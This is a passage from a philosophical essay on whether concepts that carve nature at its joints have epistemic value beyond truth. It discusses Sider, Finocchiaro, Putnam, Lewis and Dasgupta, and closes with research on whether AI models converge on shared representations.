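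We could instead choose the features that people care about. De Benedetto (2025), in *Conceptual Progress in Science*, argues that scientists improve concepts by making them more useful for thinking in general and by fitting them to the goals of a particular scientific community. In his examples, Copernicus made the concepts of astronomy simpler and more coherent, while economists made the concept of national well-being more complicated because they wanted to measure more than economic growth. If the value of a concept depends partly on goals like these, we can explain much of what is good about scientific concepts without mentioning joints. But a community that wanted to know which objects were wug would then have good reason to think in terms of dax, and we couldn't say that it was missing anything.

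A realist would say that shape is a real feature of the objects and being wug isn't. If the scoring is restricted to real features, nature's joints help explain the scores, and the scores measure the value of fidelity to those joints as a means to truth. Without that restriction, the scores measure usefulness for a particular set of questions instead of fidelity. Neither version supports Sider's stronger claim that a person who thinks in worse concepts is worse off even if she learns just as much.

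## Weighing good concepts against true beliefs

Suppose Sider is right anyway, and fidelity has some value of its own. Someone who wants to get things right then has two aims, truth and fidelity, which may conflict. Finocchiaro asks how to balance them, and starts from a similar conflict within the pursuit of truth.

In the 1890s the philosopher William James pointed out that gaining truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Believing everything would gain the most truths and believing nothing would avoid all errors, so people who care about both have to strike a balance. James thought that temperament decides where they strike it. He compared those who fear error above all to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

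A small calculation shows how much the balance matters. Let a true belief be worth 1 and let a false one cost *c*. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected value of believing it is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 1, a person should believe anything that is more likely true than false, but if *c* is 9, only what is more than 90 per cent likely.

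### Seeking the joints and avoiding the gruesome

Finocchiaro thinks the pursuit of fidelity likewise has two goals: getting joint-carving beliefs, which have positive value, and avoiding gruesome beliefs, which have negative value. A person can care more about one goal than the other. Someone who cared more about getting joint-carving beliefs might have started thinking in terms of nephrite and jadeite at the first hint that jade was two minerals. A more cautious person would have waited, and might have kept missing a real division.

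His illustration is a dispute about whether "some" and "all" both mark joints in the logical structure of the world. A list of basic concepts needs only one of them, because the other can be defined from it using "not", as with "and" and "or". But choosing one seems arbitrary, and including both seems redundant. Sider includes both because, in Finocchiaro's terms, he would rather risk marking a nonexistent joint than risk missing a real one.

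McSweeney (2019) argues in *Following logical realism where it leads* that if the world has logical structure, we are deeply ignorant of it, because either we can't know which of our logical concepts capture it or none of them does. She concludes that people who believe in this structure should change how they investigate it, not that it doesn't exist.

Finocchiaro also counts Cowling (2013), in *Ideological parsimony*, among the cautious. Cowling holds that we have more reason to believe a theory if it uses fewer kinds of primitive concept. (He calls a concept primitive if the theory leaves it undefined, whether or not anyone thinks in terms of it.) But "some" and "all" are presumably concepts of the same kind, so by this standard a theory with both would be no worse than a theory with one. Cowling may therefore be less cautious about this pair than Finocchiaro suggests, though his principle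 would count against adding a concept of a new kind.

Finocchiaro suggests that if no single balance is the rational one, there may be no fact about which of these philosophers has the best strategy. But they disagree about which concepts carve at the joints, and claims about that are true or false. If "all" doesn't mark a joint, then Sider has made an error, and James's original balance already covers the risk of error. Finocchiaro points out that Adam could think in Fahrenheit without believing that Fahrenheit carves at the joints. So a better example would involve someone choosing which concepts to think in.

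Avoiding poor concepts can conflict with having true beliefs. A person can withhold judgment about whether an emerald is green, but can't think about emeralds without using some concept. A medieval physician whose concepts of illness were all poor could have avoided beliefs that relied on them only by having no beliefs about illness. He would then have lost some true beliefs, such as that certain fevers return every other day.

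### Five rankings

How bad this loss would be depends on how truth and fidelity compare. Finocchiaro distinguishes five possible rankings, adapting terms that Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz use for comparing goods in general. An imaginary alien whose concepts are all as bad as grue illustrates the differences. It can either learn some telephone numbers or exchange some of its concepts for better ones, and the exchange wouldn't affect how much truth its beliefs contain.

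| Ranking | What it could imply for the alien |
|---|---|
| Any amount of truth is better than any amount of fidelity | Learning one telephone number is better than exchanging every bad concept for a perfect one |
| Enough truth is better than any amount of fidelity | One telephone number may be worth less than a perfect set of concepts, but a million are worth more |
| Enough of either can make up for any amount of the other | A thousand telephone numbers are worth more than ten good concepts, but less than fifty |
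| Enough fidelity is better than any amount of truth | One good concept may be worth less than a million telephone numbers, but a perfect set is worth more than any number of them |
| Any amount of fidelity is better than any amount of truth | A slightly better concept of colour is worth more than avoiding a million false beliefs |

Finocchiaro expects most philosophers to find the last two rankings implausible. He suspects many will be drawn to one of the first two, but he thinks those are also mistaken.

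The second ranking is more moderate than it may look. Suppose each truth is worth 1, and fidelity is worth at most 1,000, when all of a person's concepts match the world perfectly. Then 1,001 truths outweigh any improvement in concepts, but ten truths don't outweigh a large improvement. This depends on fidelity having a maximum value. If every joint-carving belief adds some value, as Finocchiaro's account suggests, the total could keep growing as a person acquires more.

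### Putnam's argument

To show that truth doesn't outrank fidelity, Finocchiaro uses an argument by Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who described the square peg. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, was attacking the view that a theory could pass every test anyone might set and still be false. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a consistent theory that passes every test. Assume that it implies that there are infinitely many things, and that there really are.
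2. A consistent theory has a "model", which is a collection of objects, such as numbers, together with an assignment of words to those objects that makes every sentence of the theory true. A theorem of logic guarantees that this theory has models of every infinite size, so we can pick one with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
3. Pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world, leaving nothing out.
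4. Let each word apply to the things in the world whose partners it applied to in the model.
5. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

The same method works on a small scale. Suppose a theory implies that exactly three things exist, one a dragon and another a treasure, and that the dragon guards the treasure. We can build a model from the numbers 1, 2 and 3 by letting 1 be the dragon and 2 the treasure, and saying that 1 guards 2. Now suppose the world consists of a spoon, a cup and a bracelet.

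| Object in the model | Thing in the world | Word that applies to both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spoon | "dragon" |
| 2 | cup | "treasure" |
| 3 | bracelet | neither |

If we also let "guards" stand for a relation that holds only between the spoon and the cup, the whole theory comes out true.

The method would fail if the world contained only two things or if the theory contradicted itself. Lewis (1984) writes in *Putnam's Paradox* that, with those exceptions, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. He adds that this part of the argument needs no advanced mathematics and doesn't require the theory to have passed any tests, so it applies even to the theory about the dragon, which would presumably fail most of them.

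Putnam asks what makes it wrong to interpret "dragon" as meaning a particular spoon, since such an interpretation can fit everything the speakers say. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) explains that one strange assignment can make up for another. "All cows are mammals" stays true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to a set that includes all of them. Someone might object that words have to refer to things that cause people to use them. Putnam replies that how the word "causes" gets its reference is just as puzzling, so we could reinterpret that word too.

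### Reference magnetism

Lewis finds the conclusion incredible and thinks it comes from the assumption that words refer to whatever would make the speakers' theory true. This assumption often works when someone adds a new word to a language. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, and if one person committed them, the name refers to that person. But the detective's other words, such as "murder", already have referents. If every word had to get its referent this way at once, no settled words would limit what the others could refer to.

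Lewis therefore adds another condition, which he credits to G. H. Merrill. Some things and classes are more eligible than others to be a word's referent because they match the joints in nature better. The correct interpretation best balances making people's theory true against giving their words natural referents. An interpretation on which "guards" stands for a relation between one spoon and one cup does badly by this standard. Philosophers call this view "reference magnetism". Wolfgang Schwarz sets it out in *Lewis on magnetism* but doubts that Lewis held it.

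Putnam could say that "words refer to natural properties" is one more sentence to reinterpret. Lewis answers that the correct interpretation must assign natural referents to words, not just make that sentence true. Similarly, a cook can't follow a recipe that requires eggs by calling the flour "eggs".

Reference magnetism allows people to talk and think about gerrymandered things. Lewis notes that "grue" is a word of our language, and he refers to an object made of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. So even if naturalness helps determine what people's beliefs are about, a person can have true beliefs that use bad concepts. Shamik Dasgupta has since challenged the assumption that naturalness is worth caring about, using an argument similar to Putnam's.

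### Whether truth is ever this cheap

Finocchiaro treats Putnam's argument as a way to get as much truth as possible by caring less about fidelity. If enough truth were better than any amount of fidelity, he argues, we should welcome the argument as our "epistemic salvation", since it would give us the higher good with very little loss. But nobody welcomes it, and Lewis writes that finding a true theory becomes "a worthy goal" again only when we limit ourselves to natural referents. Finocchiaro concludes that the first two rankings are false.

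A veritist can object that Putnam's argument doesn't give anyone more true beliefs. Suppose Li Si believes that Zhang San's bracelet is 200 years old, when it is only 20. We could interpret the sentence "the bracelet is 200 years old" so that "the bracelet" refers to a church built 200 years ago. The sentence would then be true, but Li Si was thinking about the bracelet, so she would still be wrong about its age. Lewis distinguishes truth on some interpretation from truth on the intended one, and a veritist only needs to value the second. The reinterpretation doesn't give people more of that, so the veritist can explain without mentioning fidelity why nobody welcomes it.

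Finocchiaro could reply that this assumes Li Si's belief is about the bracelet, which is the kind of fact that Putnam's argument calls into question. But the veritist's objection works whichever theory of reference is right. If Lewis is right, the strange interpretation was never correct, and Li Si's belief is false. If words and thoughts refer to whatever makes a person's beliefs true, then Li Si's beliefs were true all along, provided they were consistent and the world contains enough things, and she didn't have to give up any good concepts to make them true. She doesn't face a choice between truth and fidelity in either case, so her reaction can't show which is worth more.

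It would be disappointing to learn that nearly every consistent theory is true, since a theory about dragons would then be as true as chemistry. Finocchiaro takes this to show that the goal of getting things right depends partly on the value of fidelity. It might instead show that people who want truth want something other than what all consistent theories have in common. A veritist can even agree that our beliefs wouldn't be about anything definite without joints. Joints would then help make true belief possible, but it wouldn't follow that using joint-carving concepts has a value of its own.

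An argument like Finocchiaro's can work when the exchange it relies on can actually be made. Cowling compares simplifying a theory by positing fewer things with simplifying it by using fewer primitive concepts. If the number of things always mattered more, metaphysicians could improve their theories by replacing things with concepts. For example, they could replace "there are chairs" with "it is chairing", on the model of "it is raining", and continue until they had a huge vocabulary and no objects. Cowling infers that the two kinds of simplicity matter equally. Philosophers can rewrite their theories in this way, but Li Si can't correct her belief about the bracelet by noticing that her words could have meant something else.

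People can easily form true beliefs by designing concepts that are hard to misapply. For example, if a forecaster calls a day "rainish" when it is either rainy or not rainy, her belief that tomorrow will be rainish will be true. But Treanor and Sass can reply that this belief contains almost no truth.

The alien's choice is a better test, because it can improve its concepts without losing any truth. Anyone who thinks fidelity has much value of its own will probably prefer a perfect set of concepts to one more telephone number. That is a reason to reject the first ranking that doesn't depend on Putnam's argument. A defender of the second ranking can agree about one telephone number and claim only that enough telephone numbers would be worth more than the concepts. This is hard to refute with examples, since few people have clear intuitions about how many telephone numbers a good concept is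 worth.

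## Dasgupta's challenge: why naturalness should matter at all

Comparing telephone numbers with good concepts makes sense only if good concepts have some value of their own. Dasgupta argues in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018) that nobody has explained why they would have it. His opponents are realists about natural properties, such as Lewis and Sider, who hold that the world has joints whatever anyone thinks. Realists usually add that people represent the world better by thinking in terms of natural properties than in terms of properties like grue, even if they believe just as many truths either way.

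Dasgupta thinks realists need this addition, because there would be little reason to care about naturalness if it had no bearing on how to think. They also have to treat it as objective. If green were the better concept only because people have long used it, as Goodman held, its being better would have nothing to do with the joints in nature. Sider accepts both points and counts himself among Dasgupta's chief targets.

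According to Dasgupta, realists cannot get from the metaphysical claim that green is natural to the claim that people ought to think in terms of green. Lewis often made the same sort of complaint about other philosophers. He said that giving something an impressive name doesn't make it deserve the name, any more than being called Armstrong gives a person mighty biceps. Dasgupta applies this point to Lewis's own word, "natural". Calling a property natural may suggest that it ought to guide our theories, but realists still have to show that it should.

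### One round of the argument

Suppose green and blue are natural properties, and call grue and bleen "gratural". More generally, gratural properties stand to natural ones as grue and bleen stand to green and blue. Lewis thought that every class of things is a property. If he is right, being gratural is itself a property, which grue has and green lacks.

A realist might say that we should think in terms of green because green things are alike. To test this, take three stones:

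- Stone A is green, and somebody saw it last year.
- Stone B is green, and nobody will see it before 3000.
- Stone C is blue, and nobody will see it before 3000.

A and B are both green, while A and C are both grue. The realist says A resembles B in colour but doesn't resemble C, so anyone who groups A with C misses a real likeness. But on Lewis's view, things resemble one another by sharing natural properties. Someone else could call two things "grimilar" if they share gratural properties. A is then grimilar to C but not to B, and anyone who groups A with B misses a real grimilarity.

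The realist now has to explain why similarity matters and grimilarity doesn't. Replying that similarity is the more natural relation doesn't help, because grimilarity is the more gratural one, and the aim was to explain why naturalness matters. The realist could instead say that similar things obey the same laws, but a parallel claim can be made about grimilarity.

| What the realist appeals to | Its counterpart |
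|---|---|
| Similarity, or sharing natural properties | Grimilarity, or sharing gratural properties |
| Laws, or simple generalisations about natural properties | "Graws", or simple generalisations about gratural properties |
| Reference, which favours natural properties as the meanings of words | "Greference", which favours gratural ones |

Every explanation in the left column links naturalness to something else, whose importance then needs explaining too. Sider compares this demand for further explanation to Putnam's argument about reference, since both can be repeated against each new reply.

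Green is a more useful concept than grue for people who can see and who want to find things in grass. A green bracelet is harder to find in long grass than a blue one, regardless of when anyone first sees it. Dasgupta can accept explanations of this kind, which depend on people's eyesight, surroundings and interests. He denies that anything makes green the better concept for every possible thinker, including one with no such interests.

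### Where the categories come from

Dasgupta concludes that we should go back to something like Goodman's view, on which the world is a "structureless mess" and people project their own categories onto it. On this view, emeralds still wouldn't change colour if people's habits changed. Dasgupta (2025) illustrates this in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* with the offside rule in football. A striker is offside if she is closer to the opposing goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passes to her. Whether she is offside depends only on where the players are, and the referee can get it wrong. But the rule in 1866 referred to the third-last opponent. People later changed it because they enjoyed the resulting game more, and nobody thinks the change corrected a mistake about the true nature of offside.

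On Dasgupta's view, green is like offside. Li Si is right to think of her bracelet as green, and the aliens are right to think of it as grue, because people like her and the aliens are interested in different things. No further fact settles which of them has the better concept. Gómez Sánchez accepts part of this. She allows that facts about us help explain why naturalness matters, and thinks this is harmless as long as the usual principles of reasoning keep their authority.

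The argument doesn't seem to support the conclusion that the world has no structure. Even if nobody can explain why people ought to think in terms of natural properties, those properties may still exist. Electrons could resemble one another whether or not it is better to notice that they do. But the weaker conclusion, that nobody is obliged to think in terms of natural properties, would still be a serious problem for Sider, because his thesis is about the value of joint-carving.

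### Changing the subject

A realist might respond that scientists ought to look for laws, and that this is simply part of what "ought" means here. Dasgupta will say that another community could use the word for a different relation, and that scientists "grought" to look for graws. The realist can answer that what scientists grought to do is irrelevant. Sider compares bringing it up to announcing that six out of ten scientists prefer bubble gum to lollipops. He developed this reply from conversations with Jonathan Schaffer, but attributes it to a "Schafferian" because Schaffer wouldn't put it so bluntly.

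Sider thinks every defender of realism has to say something like this eventually, but that saying it straight away is too quick. He points to P. F. Strawson's attempt to solve the problem of induction by claiming that part of what "reasonable" means is reasoning from past cases to future ones. Other people might become more confident, with every black raven they see, that the next one won't be black. They would have been wrong every time, and would take that as a reason to keep reasoning this way. They could also say that their kind of reasoning is part of what they mean by "reasonable". If Strawson can say no more than they can, it looks as though we call our way of reasoning reasonable only because of how we happen to use a word, and the Schafferian has the same problem with "ought".

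### Martinis and lithium

Sider's own reply depends on what it takes for a claim to be objective. He rejects the natural test, that a claim is objective if it would be true whatever people thought or said, because of a case from the philosopher Karen Bennett. Some bars serve a drink made with sour apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass and call it an appletini. Purists deny that it is a martini. Suppose linguists find that in English any alcoholic drink in a V-shaped glass counts as a martini. Appletinis are then martinis, and they still would have been if everyone had spoken like the purists, just as cats would still have had four legs if "cat" had meant ostrich. So the claim that appletinis are martinis passes the test, yet what to count as a martini still seems to be something for people to decide rather than investigate.

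Sider therefore looks at other meanings the words could have had. On his account, a sentence fails to be objective if there is another meaning that satisfies all of these conditions:

- It would make the sentence true where it is actually false, or false where it is actually true.
- People could give the word this meaning and still use it for the same job.
- The meaning is at least as natural as the actual one.

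The purists' meaning of "martini" satisfies all three. If "martini" meant cow, "appletinis are martinis" would be false, but the word would no longer be used to classify drinks, so the cow meaning doesn't threaten objectivity.

An example about lithium shows why the last condition is included. If Mars contained a single atom of lithium, people who used "lithium" to mean "lithium, except for that atom" would speak almost exactly as we do, but "there is lithium on Mars" would be false in their language. It is still an objective matter whether there is lithium on Mars, and Sider thinks this is because the other meaning carves nature so badly.

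He then applies the account to the claim that scientists ought to look for laws. He assumes that a correct account of this "ought" will mention some natural properties, which he labels *N*. For a person *x* to be obliged to aim at a proposition *p* is then for the relation φ(*x*, *p*, *N*) to hold. Dasgupta can replace *N* with gratural counterparts, *N*′, and define "grought" as φ(*x*, *p*, *N*′). If "ought" had that meaning, "scientists ought to look for laws" would be false. But because *N*′ is much less natural than *N*, grought is much less natural than ought. It therefore threatens the objectivity of the claim no more than the odd meaning of "lithium" threatens the objectivity of chemistry.

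This is open to a charge of circularity, because Dasgupta asked why naturalness should matter and Sider has used naturalness to decide which meanings matter. The aliens could define "grobjective" in the same way as "objective", with graturalness in place of naturalness, and it would then be a grobjective truth that they grought to look for graws. Sider replies that realists claimed that the value of naturalness is objective, which it is on his account. They never claimed that the two sets of concepts had nothing in common. He adds that ordinary questions in physics, which everyone treats as objective, wouldn't be grobjective, so someone who asks about grobjectivity has changed the subject.

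Sider says he isn't trying to persuade Dasgupta. People can reasonably go on believing in an external world without an argument that would convert a sceptic, and he thinks a realist can likewise use realist assumptions to explain why Dasgupta's argument fails. This is a fair description of what a defence has to do, but the aliens could defend themselves equally well, using their own concepts to explain why green is no threat to the grobjective standing of grue. Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, complains that Sider gives non-realists no reason to become realists.

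One might also worry that it isn't objective which alternative meanings do "the same job" as "ought", or how natural a meaning has to be. A point about laws in Sider's *Accept no substitutes* (2025) may help. He holds that realism requires it to be objective what the laws are, but doesn't require the boundaries used in defining objectivity to be objective. That seems right, since we can be sure that Mars has lithium without being sure where "objective" stops applying.

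The reply is also limited in what it defends. Sider admits that he has no finished account of "ought", but he suggests that we are obliged to look for laws because our world has many, so people who look for them tend to find them. He calls such a world "congenial". This gives scientists a reason to look for laws, but only as a means to finding truths, so it doesn't help with Li Si's belief about the bracelet when she has nothing left to find out.

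### Building the value in

Isaac Wilhelm answers Dasgupta in three ways. One relies on Wilhelm's view that explanation by its nature requires natural properties. If explaining things is objectively valuable, and nobody can explain anything in gratural terms, then natural properties are more valuable to think with than gratural ones.

But some explanations use gratural terms. For example, the bracelet is either grue or a cow because it is grue. Wilhelm allows for such cases by requiring only that an explanation use properties about as natural as those in the fact it explains. This weakens the argument a good deal, because aliens who explain grue facts in grue terms meet the requirement, and the value of explanation gives them no reason to switch to explaining facts about green. Dasgupta can also introduce "grexplanation", which by its nature requires gratural properties, and ask why explanation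 is more valuable than grexplanation, though Wilhelm is willing to say that it just is.

Another of his accounts makes the preference for natural properties part of what objective value is. A supporter of some rival value could say the same about gratural properties, so he suggests that each kind of value comes first by its own standard. If "should" refers to objective value, then we should care about objective value and not about the rival. But the aliens, who use "should" for the rival value, also speak truly when they say they "should" care about the rival. This is close to the Schafferian reply, and it leaves the same worry that the choice of words is arbitrary.

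The remaining account starts from the role that naturalness plays in philosophers' theories. Natural properties are supposed to account for similarity and appear in laws, and being valuable to think with may be part of the same role. But writing "must be valuable to the firm" in a job description doesn't make an employee valuable. If the firm knows nothing else about her, it still has to find out whether she meets that condition. Similarly, even if green is natural in the sense that green things resemble one another, someone would have to show that it is also valuable to think with.

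### Values that need no explanation

Dasgupta assumes that if a property ought to appear in our theories, something must explain why. Andrews gives the realist a simpler answer, which is to reject this assumption. Andrews proposes that natural properties have intrinsic epistemic value, meaning that nothing outside them makes them valuable.

Someone who says that a value has no explanation should be able to say why none is needed, since otherwise the same answer could protect any claim. Andrews argues that if natural properties have the value in themselves, the only possible explanation would be to restate that they have it. He accepts that realists then have to be modest, because if the joints are independent of our theories, any property we take to be natural might turn out not to be.

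Andrews also argues that Dasgupta faces the same demand. On Dasgupta's view, the properties that ought to appear in theories are the ones people prefer. Andrews calls these "prefatural" and asks why preference should matter. If Dasgupta answers that preferences explain value, Andrews asks why we should care whether a value has an explanation. Dasgupta will have to stop giving reasons at some point, and Andrews thinks that if Dasgupta may stop at preference or explanation, a realist may stop at naturalness.

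This works against an opponent who thinks that preferring a concept creates a genuine obligation to use it, but Dasgupta doesn't have to think so. He can say that people use green because it suits them, and that this creates no obligation that needs explaining. Realists make the stronger claim that the aliens are getting something wrong, so it isn't unfair to ask realists for more explanation. The aliens could also adopt Andrews's answer and say that gratural properties have intrinsic value that needs no explanation. One side would be mistaken, but Andrews gives neither a way to find out which.

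Cheong thinks most existing replies to the challenge fail because they don't identify a source of value that anyone would find intuitive. Cheong tries to make it easier to see how a property could be objectively valuable to theorise about, and combines this with the view that natural properties are themselves primitive sources of value. This value is of the kind associated with truth, so a veritist may find it less foreign than Sider's. But if the source is primitive, nothing further explains why it confers value, and the aliens can claim a primitive source of value too.

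Kris McDaniel has proposed defining a fundamental property, roughly, as one that people ought to use in forming their theories, rather than starting with natural properties and asking why we ought to think in terms of them. Anyone who grants that a property is natural in this sense has already granted that it matters, so Dasgupta's challenge doesn't arise. But the definition makes it harder to use naturalness to account for similarity and laws, as Lewis did. It would be odd if two electrons were alike because of what anybody ought to believe about them. McDaniel would also need some reason to think that green meets the definition and grue doesn't.

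### A joint in the word "right"

In his 2025 chapter, Dasgupta agrees with Andrews and McDaniel that realists have to posit a basic normative fact, meaning a fact about what is right or ought to be that holds in virtue of nothing else. Unlike them, he thinks there are no such facts.

Dasgupta says a belief "fits" if it uses the right concepts, which is close to what Finocchiaro means by fidelity. A belief's fit is objective if it doesn't depend on who is thinking. A referee's belief that a striker is offside fits only because of the game we like to play, whereas realists think the belief that electrons have negative charge fits because of how the world is.

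If naturalness matters, it must be right for everyone to think in terms of natural properties. But if people who think in terms of grue call their own concepts "gright", the realist has to explain why being right is better than being gright. Suppose the realist cites a further feature of naturalness, *F*. Graturalness, the grue-thinkers' counterpart to naturalness, will have a matching feature, *G*, and the realist must then explain why *F* matters more than *G*. Dasgupta concludes that this series of explanations has to end with something that matters in its own right. Otherwise, each explanation of why naturalness matters will rely on another claim about what matters.

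A realist might try to stop the argument earlier by denying that there are any gratural properties. On a view from David Armstrong that Dasgupta discusses, green may correspond to a universal, a real entity that all green things share, while grue corresponds to none. Dasgupta replies that this would be a real difference between green and grue but not yet a reason to think in terms of either. He compares a universal to an appendage attached to the property. Someone who learned that green has an appendage and grue has none could still ask why that should affect how to think about emeralds.

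He therefore introduces the term "normative significance" for whatever would break the tie, if anything does. The aliens can't match it by defining a counterpart, because he stipulates that the term refers to something that would make the two sides unequal. But the stipulation doesn't ensure that such a thing exists, or that naturalness has it if it does. Aliens who believed in normative significance could think that graturalness had it.

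Dasgupta himself doesn't believe in it, and concludes that we can imagine the world as it is in itself but that no such thing is real. His *From Plotinus to Rorty* presents a starker choice, with no position in between. Either reality as a whole has a normative source, as the ancient philosopher Plotinus thought, or truth and goodness are social constructions with no objective basis, as Rorty thought.

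### Whether truth survives the argument

If Dasgupta's argument works against fidelity, it may also work against truth. Say that a belief has "gruth" if somebody forms it before 3000 and it is true, or forms it later and it is false. All of Li Si's true beliefs also have gruth. A veritist who says that truth is valuable for its own sake has to explain why gruth isn't. It isn't enough to say that true beliefs represent the world accurately, because beliefs with gruth represent it "graccurately", and the veritist would then have to explain why accuracy is valuable and graccuracy isn't.

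Dasgupta accepts something like this result. He notes that there is a truth-like property for every set of beliefs, and that if none of these properties carves at the joints, it means little to say that a belief's "truth" depends only on the world. He even doubts whether there is an objective line between a thinker and the world. Suppose Li Si sees a square tile. We would say that its shape is a fact about the tile and not about her. But she also has the property of being such that the tile is square. If nothing in the world marks the line between thinkers and everything else, another community could count this property as part of her point of view, and by their standards the tile's shape would then depend on her.

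Other values seem to be in the same position. Many people think pain is bad in itself, and it is hard to say why without mentioning something else whose badness needs explaining. Andrews quotes Dorr, who doubts that any claim about intrinsic value could be explained to Dasgupta's satisfaction. Someone who is surer that pain is bad than that every value has an explanation therefore has a good reason to reject Dasgupta's demand for one. Dasgupta would reply that the difficulty shows how much people have taken for granted.

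A veritist can't separate truth from fidelity by pointing to the harm that error causes. Someone who aimed at gruth in the year 3001 would believe that the edge of a cliff was solid ground, while an alien with only true beliefs about grue needn't come to any harm. But the harm in the first case is practical, and matters because the person wants to stay alive. It can't show that truth has final epistemic value, for the same reason that lasers and smartphones can't show that good concepts have it.

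The veritist could say instead that aiming at truth is part of what belief is, so a creature that aimed at gruth would have some other state of mind. This is a better answer, because people do give up a belief when they find that it is false, but they can keep one after learning that it uses a gerrymandered concept. Sider can give Dasgupta the same kind of answer about graturalness, though, since he thinks that belief also aims at joint-carving. He and the veritist would then be back to disagreeing about the nature of belief.

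So a veritist can't use Dasgupta's argument to reject fidelity and keep truth. Sass's case against Sider is unaffected, though, because Sass asks only that we accept no more basic values than we need, not that those values have explanations.

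## Whether AI models arrive at the same categories as each other and as science

Dasgupta asks why anyone should care about joints. Whether there are any is a separate question, and AI models may offer some evidence about it. A modern model isn't given a list of natural kinds; its training starts from random settings and adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. If models with different designs and different data end up grouping things in the same way, perhaps those groups were already there in nature. A realist would count each model as an independent source of evidence for them.

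### Points in a space

A trained model turns each input, such as a picture or sentence, into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space where inputs that the model treats alike lie close together. This space, the model's learned representation, resembles Gärdenfors's similarity space, except that it comes from training instead of people's judgments about what looks alike.

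Researchers can't usefully compare two models' coordinates directly, because the fortieth number in one model has nothing to do with the fortieth in the other. Instead, they often list each item's nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear on both lists. Suppose an image model receives pictures of six things, a language model receives captions for the same pictures, and we list each item's two nearest neighbours in each model.

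| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Blackbird | bat, flamingo | flamingo, bat | 2 |
| Flamingo | bat, blackbird | blackbird, bat | 2 |
| Bat | blackbird, flamingo | flamingo, tiger | 1 |
| Tiger | zebra, striped deckchair | zebra, bat | 1 |
| Zebra | tiger, striped deckchair | tiger, bat | 1 |
| Striped deckchair | zebra, tiger | zebra, tiger | 2 |

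The models share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.75. Some of that overlap could be chance, because each item has only five possible neighbours and two unrelated models would score 0.4 on average. In general, with *n* items and *k* neighbours each, the average score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1).

### The convergence claim

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that models that could do more visual tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar tended to match the pictures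 that the vision models represented as similar.

The highest of these image–language scores was about 0.16. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. But on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a serious difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about models that learn which observations occur close together in time. For an ideal model of this kind, the similarity of observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

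log [P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If wrists appear in 10 per cent of scenes and bracelets in 5 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 0.5 per cent. If they actually appear together in 4 per cent, the ratio is 8 and the similarity, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is 3. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, any two pictures occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so an ideal image model and an ideal language model would arrive at the same similarities.

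Huh and colleagues accept that their argument holds strictly only if pictures and descriptions contain the same information. But many sentences fit one picture, and it is hard to think of a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech".

The argument also bases convergence on which things occur together, an idea close to Boyd's property clusters. But frequencies in a collection of photographs depend on what people photograph as well as on what the world contains. In their own study of colour, for example, Huh and colleagues found that language models and image statistics both arrange colours roughly as human vision does. Cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, so this agreement is about how things look to people rather than the physics of light.

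### Disputes about the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. Some measures give higher scores to representations with more numbers per item, even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models also tend to have more layers, each with its own representation. Researchers usually try every pair of layers and report the best score, so having more layers raises the chance of a high score by luck.

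Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that pictures go with the wrong ones, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. A corrected score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.6, for example, becomes 0.375.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure called CKA, which compares the overall layout of the points, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things are neighbours but not in how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*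 (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Similarity in neighbours might be enough for a realist, since having the concept of a bird depends more on which things go together than on exact distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items and still counted ten neighbours, the score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many cars, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car at the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption naming the same make.

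The larger collection didn't have this effect on pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models also stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items, but in a collection of 15 million that is 150,000 neighbours. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

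In a further test, longer captions improved agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level that two vision models reached with each other. Missing detail in the captions therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

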